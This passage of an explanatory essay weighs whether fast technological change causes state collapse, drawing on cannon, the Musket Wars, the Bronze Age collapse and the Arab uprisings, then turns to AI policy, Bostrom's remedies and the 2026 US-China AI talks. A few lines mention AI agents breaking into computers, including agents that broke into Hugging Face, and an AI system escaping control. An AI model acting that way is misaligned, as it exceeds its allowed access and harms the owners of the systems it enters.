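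Hammond considers this growth of central power a step towards freedom. He told the Center for Humane Technology that property rights, the rule of law and religious freedom in some cases came from a stronger state, after technology had favoured larger armies and tax collection. If he is right, cannon helped build the modern state as well as destroy the small lordships.

The guns were only part of the cause. Castile and Aragon came together through a royal marriage in 1469, and many lords gave up their independence in return for offices and pensions. By the 1530s Italian engineers were building low, thick, angled walls that could withstand bombardment, so the adaptation lag was roughly 80 years. Small states also lasted a long time. The Holy Roman Empire still had some 300 territories in 1648, two centuries after cannon became effective. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more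 or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

### Muskets among the Māori

The Musket Wars in New Zealand are the strongest evidence in the table that a new weapon can cause mass killing, but the first muskets did little for the Māori tribes that bought them. When Ngāpuhi, a northern tribe, first took muskets into battle in about 1807, they lost to Ngāti Whātua warriors who had only traditional weapons. The guns were unreliable, slow to reload and expensive. In 1820 one musket cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs, according to Keane in *Musket wars*.

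The danger came when one tribe had hundreds of muskets and its neighbours had few or none. In 1821 the Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika acquired 300 muskets, and over the next few years he defeated tribes from Auckland to Rotorua. The survivors and other tribes then raced to buy guns. They also redesigned their forts, adding a trench and firing position behind the inner fence and hanging bundles of green flax to deaden enemy shot. NZHistory, a New Zealand government website, says easy victories ended once all the tribes had muskets. In 1832, for example, Waikato tribes drove back a Ngāpuhi invasion.

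Keane estimates that about 20,000 people died from direct and indirect causes. The population was perhaps 100,000, so the wars may have killed a fifth of it. Both numbers are uncertain, but a fifth is above Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold for worldwide devastation.

The historian Angela Ballara argues that the wars were about custom and old scores, so they would have happened without muskets, which only made them more destructive. She and James Belich also think that potatoes contributed more to the bloodshed than muskets did. For ritual reasons, men had to grow the traditional sweet potato, but women and slaves could grow the new crop. Potatoes therefore freed men to fight for longer, and they also fed war parties on distant campaigns and paid for guns. Potatoes had come from Europe too, so this explanation changes the role of new technology without reducing it.

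Equal access to guns may have ended the killing, but this is hard to prove because European diseases and the strain of long campaigns were also wearing the tribes down. A late attack supports the idea. In 1835, when access to guns on the mainland was much more even, two tribes invaded the Chatham Islands and devastated the Moriori, a pacifist people. Tribes also sometimes chose to limit the deaths. In 1819 two branches of Ngāpuhi had access to muskets but fought each other with traditional weapons because they were close relatives.

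### The end of the Bronze Age

Around 1200 BC several kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean collapsed, and the historian Robert Drews blamed a change in warfare. According to a review of his 1993 book, *The end of the Bronze Age* (1994), he thought that the kings relied on archers in chariots, and that raiders then realised crowds of infantry with javelins and long swords could defeat the chariots and plunder the cities. Drews wrote that this possibility "had been with them for some time", so his theory depends more on a new way of fighting than on a sudden invention. Iron weapons cannot have been the cause, because they made up only about 3 per cent of weapons in the following century.

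The reviewer mainly objects that the new infantry did not always win. In 1208 BC Egypt defeated a Libyan force and killed about 10,000 of its men, although in Drews's reconstruction the Libyans fought in the new way.

Drews also overestimated the damage. Millek (2023), in *Destruction and Its Impact on Ancient Societies*, re-examines the sites one by one. Of 153 destructions that scholars had dated to about 1200 BC, he rejects 94 as misdated, poorly supported or imaginary, including 31 of the 60 he checked from Drews's work. For example, Drews had counted a destruction at Kaman-Kalehöyük in Turkey that happened more than 500 years earlier. Even so, the Greek palace states and the Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey did disappear.

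The historian Devereaux (2026) writes in *Collections* that most specialists now attribute the collapse to a combination of causes. His own summary includes drought, expensive wars and the spread of trouble from one kingdom to the next, but not new weapons. Drews's theory does not obviously explain why Greece and Anatolia, which depended on rain for their crops, suffered most, while Egypt and Mesopotamia, which could irrigate from rivers, survived in a weakened state.

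*Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc* (Manning, Kocik and colleagues, 2023) dates a severe drought to the years when the Hittite Empire was falling. Drews rejected drought as a cause of the collapse, partly because palace records from Pylos in Greece showed women and children receiving 128 per cent of the calories they needed, but conditions in one Greek kingdom are weak evidence about Anatolia. *Earliest millet cultivation reflects steppe connections, dietary flexibility, and resilience* also describes the climate stress as varying by region, and treats drought as one of several causes of the Greek collapse.

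The archaeologist Eric Cline argues in Big Think's *The late Bronze Age was the last time our world was this connected* that late Bronze Age kingdoms depended on one another too much to absorb several shocks at once. Devereaux explains that collapse could have spread as failing kingdoms sent out raiders and refugees, and their neighbours lost access to the tin they needed for bronze. This is evidence that separate troubles can make one another worse, as the general argument about breakdown requires, but a new technology may not have started them.

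Recovery was slow. The old settlement patterns and political organisation had disappeared by 1100 BC, according to *Environmental Roots of the Late Bronze Age Crisis*. Assyria did not dominate the region again until the ninth century BC, and writing did not return to mainland Greece until the eighth.

### Social media and the Arab uprisings

In his second Foundation for American Innovation essay, Hammond treats the Arab uprisings as the extreme case of political instability caused by the internet. Tunisians did use Facebook to share videos of protests that state television ignored, and the president fled in January 2011, less than a month after the protests began.

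Access to social media does not explain which governments fell in the Arab Spring. In early 2011 only about 1 per cent of people in Yemen used Facebook, compared with over 40 per cent in the United Arab Emirates, yet Yemen's president lost power and the Emirates' rulers did not. Egypt's government cut off nearly all internet access on 28 January, but the protests grew. Satellite television reached far more people than Facebook did, and world food prices were at a record high that winter.

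The armies' decisions probably mattered most. In Tunisia and Egypt, the army refused to save the president. Most of Syria's army fought for its president, and the resulting war accounts for most of the deaths. Social media may help explain why protests spread so quickly, but not why they led to elections in one country and more than ten years of war in another.

### Civilisations destroyed by other people's inventions

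Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a "black ball" is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Inventions have transformed civilisations, but he thinks nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck.

In a footnote he mentions two possible exceptions among smaller societies, Easter Island and Mesa Verde in Colorado, whose people may have ruined themselves by cutting down their forests. Both examples are doubtful. A 2024 study of ancient DNA found no sign that Easter Island's population collapsed before Europeans arrived, and the people of Mesa Verde left during a long drought and moved south.

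If there have been 30 separate civilisations and none destroyed itself this way, the true risk for each could still be almost 10 per cent. At a risk of 9.5 per cent each, there is about a 5 per cent chance that all 30 would avoid it (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). Those civilisations also had much less destructive tools than people have now, which makes their record less reassuring still.

Bostrom thinks some peoples fell to inventions made elsewhere. His example is the European technology for crossing oceans and fighting far from home, which he says could count as a black ball for the peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

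In the Americas, ships made the conquest possible, but disease caused most of the deaths. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, and the Spaniards who captured it the next year had tens of thousands of local allies. Pizarro reached the Inca Empire just after a civil war. Where disease did not help them, Europeans with better weapons achieved much less. Portuguese ships armed with cannon reached India, China and Japan in the sixteenth century but did not destroy any of these societies. In tropical Africa, where malaria killed Europeans, they traded along the coast for about 400 years before conquering most of the interior.

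Tasmania fits Bostrom's description better. Settlers with guns killed many of its few thousand Aboriginal people, and only a few hundred were left about 30 years after the British arrived in 1803, though disease contributed there too. Bostrom's claim therefore holds if destruction by an invention includes cases where the invention only made the fatal contact possible, but it does not show that better weapons are usually enough to destroy a civilisation.

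### Fast changes that did not end in collapse

Writers who collect these cases usually start with an upheaval and look back for an invention that might explain it. This method leaves out inventions that no upheaval followed, so it cannot show how often new technology leads to upheaval.

A long gap between an invention and an upheaval also makes coincidence more likely. If a country has a civil war about once every 150 years for reasons unrelated to technology, the chance of at least one in the 190 years after any given invention is 1 − e^(−190/150), or about 72 per cent. The chance of one within 20 years is only about 12 per cent. The Musket Wars, which began about ten years after the first battle with muskets, are therefore much better evidence that new technology causes upheaval than a civil war two centuries after Gutenberg.

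The telegraph sped up communication more sharply than printing did. Before a lasting cable opened in 1866, news took about ten days to cross the Atlantic by steamship; afterwards it took a few minutes. No government is known to have fallen because of the telegraph. The American Civil War started 17 years after Samuel Morse opened his first public line, but hardly anyone blames the telegraph for it, because slavery explains the war much better.

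Electricity changed daily life quickly too. About a third of American homes had it in 1920 and about two-thirds in 1930, while factories replaced their steam engines with electric motors. Electrification overlapped with the First World War and later wars, but few historians consider it a cause of them.

Japan after 1868 is a more demanding comparison, because its new government changed the army, the economy and the social order together. Within ten years it abolished some 270 feudal domains, opened a railway, introduced conscription and a national land tax, and ended the privileges of the samurai, the hereditary warrior class. The civil war of 1868–69 and the Satsuma rebellion of 1877 killed about 20,000 people in total. That is close to the toll of the Musket Wars, but Japan had about 34 million people, so the share of the population killed was more than 300 times smaller.

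Starting the count in 1868 makes Japan look calmer than it was. American warships had forced the country to open its ports in 1854, and the government of the shoguns, which had ruled for more than 250 years, fell 14 years later. The state still functioned after that, with officials who could collect taxes and give orders.

### Speed, unequal access or prior weakness

Speed alone does not distinguish the technological changes that led to upheaval from the calmer ones. Printing spread over generations and was followed by religious wars. The telegraph spread within decades, and Japan rebuilt its institutions in a single decade, both with less upheaval.

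Unequal access to weapons better explains the killing in New Zealand and Tasmania, where only one side had guns. It does not explain the Reformation, in which both sides had guns and printing presses. Unequal access can also lead to order, as it did when kings used cannon to subdue their nobles.

New Zealand's experience also suggests that faster change can reduce killing as well as increase it. Hongi Hika's sudden purchase of 300 muskets gave his tribe an advantage over its rivals, and the most one-sided killing lasted until they had caught up. If guns had spread faster to everyone, fewer people might have died. Rapid invention is most dangerous when the new weapon then spreads slowly, at least if most of the people it threatens could defend themselves with the same weapon. That would not be true of an engineered disease, because owning one gives no protection against somebody else's.

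Prior weakness is the best explanation of which states fell. The Hittites were already under pressure from Egypt and Assyria, Charles I was short of money, and the Arab rulers who lost power had little support left. But historians can find weaknesses in any state once they know that it collapsed. Egypt was also weak before 1200 BC, with Libyan raids and unrest at home, but it survived. The statistical models of state failure are less prone to this hindsight bias because they use measurements taken before states failed, and they also point to prior weakness.

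The speed of change is also hard to separate completely from the weakness of institutions, because fast change may itself weaken them, as Olson and Huntington argued. The historical cases are consistent with this argument, but none isolates the effect.

### From decades to years

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) says the historical record contains only "rapid but still governable shifts". Its own examples weaken the comparison with AI, because writing spread over centuries and people took decades both to adopt printing and to govern it. An essay from the R Street Institute similarly argues that ordinary life stayed broadly familiar for most people who lived through what textbooks call revolutions. Governments may have coped because they had so much time to adapt.

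Hammond draws the opposite lesson, that the same disorder could return in a much shorter period. Taken literally, a tenfold compression would put only 13 years between Luther's protest and the Peace of Westphalia, and the Thirty Years' War would last three. Yet much of that war's toll came from hunger and disease over many years of campaigning, and the religious divisions hardened as parents raised children in different faiths. Those processes could not run ten times faster. A transition lasting a few years would therefore not simply repeat the Reformation more quickly, though it might bring a shorter upheaval or one with different causes.

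The Musket Wars, Japan's reforms and the Arab uprisings are closer to AI scenarios in pace, and they ended very differently from one another. Two of them also involved copying. Māori tribes bought the same guns as their enemies, and Japan hired thousands of foreign experts and borrowed from European armies, schools and laws. A country leading an AI-driven transition would have no example to copy. Countries a few months behind could learn from it, but only if it had found solutions that worked.

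## Does disorder come before stability?

If the country leading an AI-driven transition has nobody to copy, it may learn what works only after something has gone badly wrong. The last step in the argument is the stronger claim that states would fail, or whole regions would partially collapse, before anyone built a new order. For that to happen, a very large disaster would have to arrive before the protection against it.

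### A race between disaster and protection

A vulnerability, in Bostrom's sense, lasts until people have protection against a dangerous technology or can no longer make it, and some vulnerabilities may be permanent. If no technology can protect cities from nuclear weapons, for example, people will have to prevent the weapons' use for as long as anyone can build them.

Whether a disaster comes before stability depends on how many vulnerabilities are open and how dangerous each one is. An earlier example compared a world with two open vulnerabilities to one with 20, where technology had sped up tenfold but responses had not. The table gives the chance of at least one disaster within ten years if the vulnerabilities are independent.

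| Yearly chance of disaster from each threat | Two threats open | 20 threats open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% |
| 2% | 33% | 98% |

With 20 threats at 2 per cent each, disaster almost certainly comes before stability, but at 0.1 per cent each it probably does not, even if technology moves just as fast. Nobody knows the real figures, so the speed of change alone is not enough to conclude that disorder must come first. A disaster also does not necessarily bring down a state, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did not threaten the survival of the American government.

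### Bostrom's four remedies

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: giving up technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance.

Bostrom thinks that stopping invention almost everywhere is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Giving up a particular line of research is more feasible. For instance, he would discourage work on cheaper ways to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not be worth the greater risk of more countries getting nuclear weapons.

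Changing motives would do little to reduce the danger from small groups, since a few remaining attackers might still cause devastation. It could help more with states, because only a handful of governments would have to change. If two rival nuclear powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do, neither would be tempted to strike first, even if it could do so safely.

Motives are harder to change when millions of people each do a little damage, as with carbon emissions. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person some of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. Suppose half the population would take it to save 1 per cent of their income. Raising the saving they would require to 2 per cent would prevent disaster only if the action saved between 1 and 2 per cent.

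Preventive policing could stop individuals whom punishment does not deter. In Bostrom's extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output, and might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. The loss of privacy and freedom would be a more serious drawback than the expense.

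Better control at home would not stop governments from fighting one another, and might make their wars worse. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, drafting soldiers and spreading propaganda. He therefore adds global governance to domestic control. A world authority could ban a dangerous weapon and inspect every country, or keep a nuclear arsenal in case a country cheated. Countries would have to give up some of their independence, and they would all suffer if the authority governed badly.

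Bostrom believes that policing and global governance together would be enough to stabilise most vulnerabilities. He also doubts that governments can safely wait until they see the danger. Governments lived with the threat of nuclear annihilation for decades and agreed on only limited disarmament. A worldwide surveillance system would take years to build, but if somebody published a simple method of mass destruction, governments might have only hours or days to respond. One compromise would be to build the system early and leave it mostly unused, but he admits that its mere existence could make oppression more likely.

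### How one danger could lead to another

Failing states, attacks by small groups and wars can lead to one another, as they did after 2001. Afghanistan, which had been at war for more than 20 years, sheltered al-Qaeda while the group prepared the attacks of 11 September. Fear of another attack helped the Bush administration win support for invading Iraq in 2003. The occupiers then disbanded the Iraqi army, and insurgents took advantage of the disorder. One insurgent group grew into the Islamic State, which captured the city of Mosul in 2014.

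Small groups can also set nuclear-armed states against each other. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. About two weeks later India struck targets in Pakistan, and the two countries fought for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire.

More powerful technology could strengthen these links. A government would have a strong reason to occupy a failed state if it believed that a group there could engineer a disease. Even a well-run country might face pressure or intervention from other states if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions and the country refused to monitor its citizens because it valued their privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, and thinks other states would have grounds for complaint.

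However, a failing state is not always a good base. Three of the four pilots in the 11 September attacks had lived in Hamburg, and they learned to fly in the United States. A group that needs laboratories, reliable electricity and specialists may do better in a functioning state.

Whether crises spread or die out depends on how many others each one causes. If each causes half a crisis on average, one crisis leads to a total of two, including the first (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If the average is 0.9, the total is ten. If it is above one, crises can keep multiplying until people change something. The wars after 2001 killed hundreds of thousands of people, but the states that broke down were already weak or had been invaded, and no strong state failed because of trouble elsewhere.

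### When fear leads to reform

Fear can also lead rivals to reach agreements. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) uses the example of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct communications link and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. They later signed treaties to limit the spread of nuclear weapons and the size of their own arsenals.

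Ferguson notes that American planners had begun to look for alternatives to all-out nuclear war before the crisis, so it was not the only cause. The early agreements did not end the arms race, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads more than doubled to about 70,000 by 1986. But the agreements show that governments can make some progress after a fright, without a collapse.

Attacks by small groups have prompted reforms too. Japan's police had been unable to prosecute Aum Shinrikyo for making nerve gas, but parliament banned making it about a month after the group's attack on the Tokyo subway. Some reforms create new risks. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI blamed on a biodefence researcher, the United States spent billions of dollars on biodefence, which put more people in contact with dangerous pathogens.

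People can learn from a disaster only if they survive it. Clauset and Woodard fitted a curve to the death tolls of past terrorist attacks. On that curve, the first attack to kill at least 100 people would have about a one in 25 chance of killing 1,000 or more, so governments would usually have a smaller attack to learn from first. An engineered disease might give no such warning, because a single release could spread around the world.

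Governments can also ignore warnings. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects this to happen with military AI. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he predicts that AI mistakes will keep killing people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He wants governments to work out in advance how such errors could start or prolong a war.

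### Three possible sequences

Disorder followed by new order is one of at least three ways a dangerous transition could end.

| Sequence | What it requires | Who expects or favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse, then order | Institutions fail faster than people can replace them, but enough survives to rebuild | Hammond expects it if governments adapt too slowly |
| Early agreement | Rivals recognise the danger, can check one another's behaviour and have time to negotiate | Ferguson argues for it |
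| One actor imposes order | A state gains a decisive strategic advantage before rivals can stop it, and uses it to protect others | Leopold Aschenbrenner favours a version in which the United States negotiates from a lead |

Collapse does not reliably produce order. Somalia has had no government in control of its whole territory since 1991, and the settlement after the First World War lasted only 20 years. Collapse may also leave the danger in place. In Bostrom's thought experiment about easily made nuclear bombs, survivors remember how to make them.

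Governments have agreed to remove a danger before it caused disorder, at least when removing it was cheap. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of the chemicals responsible. Few companies made them, and substitutes were becoming available. This disproves the idea that disorder must always come first, but governments expect far more economic and military benefit from AI than they did from these chemicals.

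Order imposed by one actor would also meet Bostrom's requirements in theory. He says a superpower could close a vulnerability if it were dominant enough to force protective measures on everyone else in an emergency. He does not say this would be legitimate or desirable.

The American nuclear monopoly came closest to providing such an opportunity. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused, and the United States did not use its monopoly to force it to accept. A state seeking a similar advantage through AI might never gain it, because rivals could sabotage its project, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose in their plan for mutual assured AI malfunction.

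A near-disaster can also be followed by partial agreement, without collapse or a single ruler, as happened after the Cuban missile crisis. A similar scare over AI could have the same result if governments survived it and had time to respond.

### Building protection first

Bostrom recommends *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, such as better systems for spotting disease outbreaks or secret weapons programmes. The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if every possible technology will eventually exist. Suppose a dangerous capability is 10 years away and the protection against it is 15 years away. Delaying the danger by two years and bringing the protection forward by two would cut the period of exposure from five years to one.

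This works only if people can tell in advance which technologies will protect them. Research on how a disease spreads can help both a vaccine designer and an attacker. Bostrom acknowledges that extra time is also of limited use if protection will always be harder to develop than the weapon.

RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy would also build protection early, by hardening the AI industry and countering AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller drew inspiration from the changes that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. They want to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, and to leave American leaders as many options as possible afterwards.

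Rideout appeals to governments that cannot agree on a slower pace, since a country can adopt it alone. Its main weakness is that one country acting alone does not stop the race, so new threats could keep arriving faster than the country prepares for them. It also does little for poorer countries, which might fail first and shelter groups that attack elsewhere.

Another RAND paper gives governments a selfish reason to prepare. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life, because people are adding unpredictable systems to infrastructure that is already complex. The important measure would then be how much of AI's benefit a country keeps after losses from accidents. For example, one country might gain ten units a year from advanced AI and lose four to accidents. A second country that started two years later,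 with the same gain but losses of only two, would catch up in total net benefit six years after it started.

Like Rideout's, this argument would weaken the belief that coming second means defeat. But it fails if the winner can use its lead to stop others from catching up, or if a single accident is catastrophic. Jackson focuses on outcomes between radical abundance and human extinction.

Preparation has to come early in any case. Predd and colleagues report that participants in a RAND crisis exercise about a "robot insurgency" thought the government would need to have a way to analyse AI and cyber incidents quickly, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan in place before the crisis began.

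### Restraint and arms control

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes replacing threats of sabotage with a "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also watch its rivals' progress closely, keep investing so that it did not fall far behind, and prepare its whole society for cyberattacks and other disruption. He models this on the secure retaliatory forces of the Cold War.

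Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. If so, there would be no single moment when one country could dominate, and the main dangers would be separate incidents, such as a terrorist attack or an AI system escaping control. Sabotaging a rival's data centres would not solve those problems.

He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and that leaders who expected a sudden leap might still attack. His strategy is therefore most convincing in a gradual transition, when the temptation to attack is weakest anyway. In a sudden transition, it would depend on how well each side had already protected itself. A rival could also see continued investment as an attempt to win the race.

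Ferguson wants to slow the competition between the superpowers through a new détente based on AI arms control. He thinks this would also reduce the pressure on American companies to behave ruthlessly. Verification is the main difficulty, as Vaynman and Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They propose a cartel instead, which could make rules quickly but could also shut out newcomers and leave a few powerful organisations in charge.

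In June 2026 Ferguson saw little sign of an agreement between the United States and China. That September, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping deal to slow AI was unlikely, but that Trump and Xi might cooperate on AI's most dangerous risks.

### The US-China dialogue on AI

The two governments have since taken some steps in that direction. They held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When President Xi visited Washington later that month, the governments agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match closely, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

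The planned US-China channel for AI incidents could reduce the risk of war by mistake, since an accident involving one country's AI might look to the other like an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. The concern is realistic, because nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had recently broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform. But the governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and agree on which ones to tell each other about.

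Before the November meeting, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent described broader aims, including sharing good practice in testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reports that no written statement included the agreement. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

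TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The two governments would also have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much human involvement is enough.

Even if both sides fully complied with the agreement, the motive for preventive war would remain. A president could order an attack on a rival's data centres without violating it, because a human would have made the decision. The technological contest also continues. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

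Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks US-China relations may not allow much more than the September results. In his view, cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up. He still sees value in talks that help both governments understand the risks. Such talks fall far short of an arms-control treaty, but they could give officials contacts and procedures to use if a crisis made a treaty possible.

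### Order that nobody can undo

Measures strong enough to prevent every disaster could cause another kind of disaster. Bostrom warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If an extreme ideology or a narrow interest group captured it, the new rulers might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live. Having separate countries gives some protection against this. For example, foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, and people in the Soviet bloc could compare their lives with those of people in the West.

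Even a small annual risk of a world government being captured adds up if nobody can reverse the capture. At 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of permanent tyranny within a century would be about 39 per cent. A world government would have to prevent a very large risk of devastation to justify that risk.

More limited measures carry less of this danger. Bostrom suggests screening laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA, so that people do not need their own machines to make it. These measures could delay or prevent some attacks without giving anyone control over the whole population, but they work only against dangers that people have already identified.

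Bostrom replies that his argument supports only narrow powers. Police would need to stop acts that almost everyone condemns, and a world authority would need to settle only disputes that could devastate civilisation. But these powers would be hard to keep narrow, because a government that can watch everyone could forbid more acts, and its opponents would be unable to organise in secret.
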